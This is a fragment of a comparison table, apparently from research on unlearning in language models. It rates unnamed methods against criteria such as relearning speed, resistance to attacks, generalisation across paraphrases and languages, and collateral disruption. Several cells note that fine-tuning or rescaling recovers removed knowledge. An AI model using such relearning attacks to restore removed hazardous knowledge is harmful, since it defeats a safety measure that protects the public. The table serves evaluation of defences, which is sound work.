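| Relearning as slow as in a never-trained model | Fails | Fails, on inserted facts | Untested | Passes in some tests on small models | Passes by construction if the filter misses nothing |
| Several attacks, one designed against the method | Fails | Fails | Partial: facts withstood its developers' attacks; no independent attacks | Partial: fine-tuning at several learning rates | Partial: withstood long fine-tuning, but rescaling sped up learning |
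| Paraphrases, languages, implications | Partial: new question format; languages untested | Fails on implications; languages untested | Partial: new wording; languages and implications untested | Untested | Languages untested |
| Low disruption at a matched budget | Fails: forgets little within the limit | Fails: forgets little within the limit | Passes | Partial: depends on the teacher; no matched limit | Partial: no loss on unrelated tests; no matched limit |
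| Knowledge from original training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in small models | Yes |
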